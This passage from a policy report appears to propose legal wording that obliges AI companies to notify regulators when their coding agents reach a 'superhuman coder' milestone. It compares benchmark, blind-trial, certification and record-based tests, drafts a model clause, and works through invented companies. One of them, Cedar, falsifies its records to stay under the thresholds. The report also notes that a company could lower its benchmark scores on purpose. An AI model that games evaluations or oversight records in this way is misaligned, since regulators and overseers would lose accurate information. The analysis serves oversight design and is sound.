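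These safeguards conflict with one another. Secrecy protects trade secrets and encourages companies to be frank, but it also stops outsiders from noticing when officials abuse or ignore what they learn. Reports to Congress and published totals are a compromise, but they would not let outsiders check a specific decision about a company. Legal protection for honest reports could ease the worry that companies would be less candid under a mandate than in informal talks, though their lawyers would still review every filing.

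## How could the milestone be written as a legal test?

A company's lawyers could argue for months over the words "every", "best" and "much" in the definition of a superhuman coder. No other law has a coding test that drafters could copy, so they would have to settle the details themselves.

### What the wording must settle

| The law must fix | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|
| Which companies it covers | A company moves its agents into a subsidiary too small to count |
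| Which system | A company reports on the model it sells and leaves out the one its staff use |
| Which tasks | Easy fixes to a website hide how well or badly the agents build models |
| Which human standard | A company picks whichever engineer gives the convenient answer |
| What success rate and cost | One lucky run, or a run costing a hundred times an engineer's pay, counts as success |
| Who measures | A company marks its own work |
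| How often | Agents cross the line just after a test, and nobody looks again for a year |
| How soon the notice is due | A company takes months to decide whether it has really crossed |
| What the notice contains | The agency gets one sentence and has to ask for the rest |

It is hard to define which companies the law should cover. In their paper on an intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues suggest applying the stronger reporting and auditing rules to companies whose systems are at the frontier of AI R&D ability, or above some threshold of it. But nobody knows which companies those are until someone tests their agents. Drafters can instead start with a figure companies already have in their accounts, such as yearly spending on computing for AI R&D, and test ability only at companies above a set level.

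The measuring period also affects how late the warning comes. Suppose a new model raises the share of code that agents write unaided from 40% to 95% overnight. A 90-day average would take 65 days to pass 80%, while a 30-day average would take 22.

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) comments line by line on a federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June. Khan found that the framework's reporting duty lacked a list of required fields, a filing schedule, a place to file and someone to settle disputes over redactions. Khan also wants the regulator to hold a complete copy of each report, so that it can check what the public version omits. According to the legislative findings in *California SB 53* (2025), such detail is needed because not all developers reported consistently or fully enough when reporting was voluntary.

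### Three precedents

Legislators have already had to regulate AI abilities they could not measure directly, and they have usually done so by setting a threshold for the number of calculations used in training. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, call this a reasonable stand-in for ability. Training compute predicts a model's performance fairly well. A threshold of 10^26 calculations would also apply only to well-funded companies, because that much computing cost about $100 million when the threshold was first proposed in 2023.

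Any fixed threshold goes out of date. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the computing power used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months, while the EU's threshold has stayed at 10^25 calculations. At that rate, a developer using a tenth of that amount would reach the threshold in about 20 months. The EU can change the threshold, but the AI Act has no formula for doing so. California's vetoed SB 1047 accounted for cheaper chips by setting its threshold at both 10^26 calculations and a training cost above $100 million. Reasoning models have since weakened the link between training compute and ability, and O'Keefe and Frazier note that some newer proposals look at a company's total spending on AI research or computing instead.

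Under the EU's rule, a model trained with more than 10^25 calculations is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, but its developer can argue that it is an exception. A coding law could similarly use something easy to count to trigger the duty, and let a slower, more accurate test end it.

O'Keefe and Frazier propose a different device, the automatability trigger, which delays a rule until AI can do most of the work of complying with it. Their example is a bill to fine anyone who exports, without permission, a costly model that makes it much easier for untrained people to engineer a pathogen. The bill would take effect one month after the Commerce Secretary found that a tool could identify the models the bill covers. Using placeholder numbers, they limit the tool's false positive and false negative rates to 1% each and its cost to $10,000 per check. The tool would also have to be available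 to every affected firm on fair terms.

This trigger takes effect when a rule becomes cheap to follow, which may be long before or long after the models become dangerous. O'Keefe and Frazier accept that it could start a rule too late. That is a serious drawback for a coding notice, because a company's agents could pass the milestone internally months before anyone sold a suitable tool to its competitors. A notice is also cheap to prepare, so there is little reason to wait for the cost to fall. The trigger would suit more expensive duties better, such as tracking defects in all AI-written work.

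The drafting is still worth copying because it includes an error rate, a price and the official who decides. The error rate determines how many false alarms to expect. Checking five companies every month means 60 checks a year, so a 1% false-positive rate would produce about one false alarm every 20 months.

Securities law relies on human judgement instead. American public companies must report most major events within four business days, and a 2002 law requires their chief executives and finance chiefs to personally certify the accounts. Much of what companies must disclose depends on whether a reasonable investor would consider it important. That standard works without a numerical threshold because courts can draw on decades of cases and investors sue when companies get it wrong. Nobody has comparable experience with AI R&D, so a coding law can borrow the deadline and the personal certification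 more safely than the open-ended standard.

### Four ways to design the test

| Design | Accuracy | Cost | Delay | Ease of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Low | Low | Days | Easy |
| Blind trial against the company's engineers | High for replacement, low for speedup | About $270,000 or more | One to two months | Moderate |
| Signed statement by officers | As good as the officers' candour | Very low | Days | Easy for opinions, risky for facts |
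| Operational records | Moderate | Low once set up | About three weeks | Moderate, if someone samples them |

A benchmark score is the simplest test to write down. Chan and colleagues, in their paper on measuring automation, rate benchmarks as highly feasible, but a legal trigger would add to their known weaknesses. Companies normally want high scores, but one hoping to avoid having to notify the government could lower its score by using a poor scaffold or a small token budget. The law would also have to name a version of the benchmark. Claude Opus 5.5 scored nine points lower on the newer of two versions of FrontierCode, and would have met a 50% threshold only on the older one.

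A blind trial, in which reviewers choose between the agents' work and the engineers', costs much more. If 100 jobs take an engineer two days each and three reviewers spend an hour on each job, the trial costs about $273,000 at METR's rate of $143.61 an hour for an experienced engineer, or about $1.4 million at five times that rate. Chan and colleagues consider such comparisons harder to run than benchmarks, partly because people's performance varies and results from different years are hard to compare. The difficulty of comparing years matters less here, because the law would compare the agents with the company's current staff.

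The trial would also miss a company whose engineers were indispensable but far more productive with agents.

To cover that case, company officers could sign a statement saying whether the company would rather lose its AI agents or all its software engineers, and whether losing the agents would reduce output more than laying off half of its engineers and researchers. The second comparison comes from Clymer and colleagues' Threshold One. If the answer to it is yes, officials would learn of a speedup that the trial missed.

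An officer who signs an honest opinion that turns out to be wrong has broken no law, and proving that an opinion was dishonest is difficult. Officers also have reason to tell investors that their coding agents are powerful and tell regulators that the agents are ordinary. If the same officers sign both statements, an agency can at least compare them. A signature carries more force when it certifies a fact, such as that the records are complete.

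Operational records show what a company actually does. They also reflect cost, since a company is unlikely to hand most of its engineering to agents that cost more than they are worth. But the most familiar one, the share of code that AI writes, is no longer much use. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from the AI safety group Apollo Research, argues that measures of how much work agents do are saturated or soon will be.

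The share of agents' code that a company merges without human edits is more informative, as is how often a person has to step in. Pistillo and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. That figure should fall as agents need less human input, though it would also fall if people answered faster.

Records need checking because a company could have staff add a comment to every change and count the change as edited. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield propose in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) that independent auditors choose a piece of work and ask the responsible staff to explain it without AI's help. Someone who had only added a comment would probably struggle. Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting faults, such as a hidden back door in a code change, to see whether reviewers catch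 them. American airport security similarly tests screeners by inserting images of fictitious weapons into their X-ray feeds.

### A model clause

This draft uses records to start the duty and a blind trial to end it. Its numbers are illustrative, and nobody has tested them.

1. This section covers any company that spent more than $500 million on computing for AI R&D in the past 12 months. Spending by companies under common control, and by contractors working on the company's models, counts as the company's own.
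2. The law presumes that a company has reached the coding milestone if both of these statements are true over any 30 days:
   - At least 80% of the changes merged into software that trains, tests or runs its models were written by AI, and no person altered how the code works.
   - In a random sample of 200 engineering jobs, AI agents finished at least half without any further human instruction that changed the work.
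3. The company must notify the agency within four business days of meeting paragraph 2, even if it disputes the presumption.
4. The notice must name the AI system and the date staff first used it. It must give the figures from paragraph 2, the system's speed and cost on the sampled jobs compared with the company's engineers, the R&D work that agents do, and the decisions that people still make.
5. The company may rebut the presumption in a trial run by an independent assessor. The assessor draws 100 jobs at random from the company's coming work. Agents do each job with the tools and computing budget that staff normally give them, and so do the engineers who would normally do it, using any tools they like. Reviewers who do not know which version is which choose the one to merge. The presumption falls if they choose the agents' version fewer than 40 times.
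6. The company must register each trial before it starts and report every result. A successful rebuttal lasts three months.
7. Every three months, each covered company must file its figures from paragraph 2. Its chief executive and head of research must certify that the records are complete. They must also state whether the company would lose more output by giving up its agents or by laying off half its engineers and researchers.
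8. The agency must keep filings confidential. It may change any number in this section after public notice and comment.
9. No company may punish, sue or silence anyone who reports in good faith that a filing is missing or false.

The clause leaves out the thirtyfold speed requirement in the forecasters' definition, because waiting for a system to meet it could delay the warning by months. The notice gives the system's speed, so officials can see how close it is to the stricter standard.

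The company has to give notice before it holds a trial, because a two-month trial would delay the warning, and at the pace of late 2026 agents' time horizons would grow by about half in that time. If the company wins, the agency keeps the notice and adds the result.

The trial lets engineers use AI because few would work without it. A pass mark of 40 balances the two possible errors. If the agents' work is as good as the engineers', so that reviewers would choose it half the time in the long run, the company has about a 2% chance of rebutting by luck. If reviewers would choose it only 30% of the time, the company has about a 2% chance of failing to rebut. At 40%, the chance of rebutting is close to even. Paragraph 6 requires registration because a company whose agents matched its engineers could otherwise keep running trials in private until one came out well, and ten attempts would give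 it about a 16% chance.

The clause leaves most of the counting to the company. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes a similar arrangement under California's SB 53, in which companies, which hold much of the expertise, disclose evidence and government bodies check it. The assessors could come from California's new system. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state has passed laws to recognise independent verification organisations and to register AI auditors, with standards for their independence. Khan suggests that with roughly five frontier labs, government assessment might be faster and more independent.

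### Three invented companies

Alder spends $4 billion a year on computing for AI R&D. On Monday 1 March 2027, its 30-day figures show that it merged 94% of relevant changes without a human edit, and that agents finished 160 of the 200 sampled jobs alone. It must notify the agency by Friday 5 March. Alder reports in the notice that agents worked 40 times as fast as the engineers who normally do these jobs, at a tenth of the cost. Alder asks for a trial, and reviewers choose the agents' version 58 times out of 100, so the presumption stands.

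Birch spends $900 million. AI writes 85% of its code, but its engineers correct most of it, so Birch merges only 45% of changes unedited. Agents finish 50 of the 200 sampled jobs alone. Birch meets neither condition and files only its quarterly figures. A law based only on whether AI wrote 80% of the code would have raised a false alarm for Birch.

Cedar spends $750 million and tries to stay below every threshold. It moves $300 million of computing into a subsidiary, leaving $450 million in the parent company. Paragraph 1 adds the two amounts together, so Cedar is still covered. Managers then tell engineers to add a comment to most changes before merging them, and to type "continue" at least once during most jobs. In its next filing, Cedar reports that it merged 55% of changes unedited and that agents finished 60 of the 200 sampled jobs alone.

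An engineer reports the instruction to the agency, which sends an assessor. The assessor samples 200 of the changes that Cedar recorded as edited and finds that 150 differ only in comments or spacing. Three-quarters of the 45% that Cedar recorded as edited were therefore not really edited, and the true share of unedited changes is about 89%. Cedar also counted 140 of the sampled jobs as needing help, but logs show that in 90 of them the only help was the word "continue". Agents had therefore finished 150 jobs alone. Cedar owed a notice, and its officers had certified false records, which is much easier to prove than a dishonest opinion.

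Cedar could still try to avoid the clause by buying finished coding tools from an independent foreign supplier. The clause would cover Cedar's use of the tools but not the supplier's own research. Cedar could also divide the work among companies with separate owners, each spending less than $500 million, and an agency would have to prove that the companies were acting together.

A real company, such as Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, might fall between Alder and Birch. Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's merged code, but the company has not published how much of that code people edited or how often agents finished jobs without help. If the presumption applied, Anthropic could probably have rebutted it, because its engineers still directed the work. The agency would still have received the notice, and the officers' quarterly answer about losing agents or half the staff might have shown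 the speedup.

### Updating the numbers

Putting numbers in the statute lets the duty start immediately. If Congress leaves the definitions to an agency, companies may wait years to learn what they must report. Khan's example is a 2022 law on reporting cyber attacks against critical infrastructure, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. The SAFE AI Act, a House discussion draft from December 2026, would let the government's testing body require companies to set and follow limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow. But *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months. At the pace of late 2026, agents' time horizons would double five times in that period, becoming 32 times as long.

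Numbers in a statute will still go out of date, so an agency needs the power to change them. Khan warns that an agency free to revise its own standards is continually open to influence from the companies with the most expertise. Requiring public notice and comment, with reasons for each change, guards against that but takes time. As a compromise, the agency could make a temporary change at once, which would expire after six months unless the public process had confirmed it.

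### Secrecy and staff reports

With so few companies, even a redacted public version of a notice could reveal who sent it. If the agency announced that it had received one notice this quarter, reporters and investors would try to guess the sender. A yearly total would reveal less. Confidentiality would not excuse a listed company from its duties to investors. A company could face a lawsuit if it told the agency it had passed the milestone while telling shareholders that its engineers were as necessary as ever.

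*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* suggests a way to discourage silence. In its scheme for cyber weapons, a government that gives no notice falls under a separate reporting duty. The quarterly filing serves the same purpose here. A company that says nothing about the milestone still has to sign figures every three months, so hiding the truth means repeating a false statement each time.

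Staff may be the only people who can see that the figures are false. California's protection for employees who fear a catastrophic danger might not cover Cedar's engineer, who knew only that colleagues were adding pointless comments, so a coding law needs its own protection. It could also reward whistleblowers, as American securities law does, with 10% to 30% of what the government collects when penalties exceed $1 million. If fines ran at the $2 million a day in Representative Moran's bill, a company that hid the milestone for 30 days could owe $60 million, and the person who exposed it could receive $6 million to $18 million. Rewards that large would encourage reports, including some weak ones that the agency would have to sift out.

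### Does any measure give a clear line?

Critics doubt that the law can draw a line. Khan argues that a duty to monitor self-improvement cannot bind anyone until researchers agree how to measure it. Bodkin and colleagues argue that nobody knows what values of the metrics proposed by Chan and colleagues indicate too much risk. They also quote an AI researcher from a survey of 25, who said that "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger of an intelligence explosion. Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks how to distinguish routine AI development from true self-improvement.

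Khan's objection applies to a law that names self-improvement but leaves the definition for later. It applies much less to a clause based on the number of unedited code changes, since a company can count those today. But relying on that count makes the surveyed researcher's point harder to answer, because a company can speed up its research by choosing better experiments without changing the share of unedited code. Updating the clause's numbers would not help, because they would still measure the wrong thing. The officers' quarterly statement partly addresses this problem, but it depends on their candour.

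Supporters can also say that a notice does not need to mark the point where danger begins. Officials use the EU's line of 10^25 calculations to choose which models to examine, and legislators did not think that models became dangerous at exactly that point. The consequences of crossing the line are modest enough that a rough one is acceptable. This defence would be much weaker if crossing the line stopped a company's work. Bodkin and colleagues want a company to stop work if its staff cannot explain what they have built. This test gives auditors something definite to grade, but it measures how well people oversee the work rather than how capable the agents are.

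The figures of 80% and 50% in the model clause are guesses, and the quarterly filings would soon show how good they were. If they were too low, every company might be above both, so the presumption would no longer separate them, and all five might ask for a trial every three months. At the METR rate of pay, that would cost the industry about $5.5 million a year. If the figures were too high, a company could pass the milestone without giving notice, and the mistake might not be discovered for months. Drafters therefore have reason to start with low figures, since setting them too low would cost little and show up in the filings.
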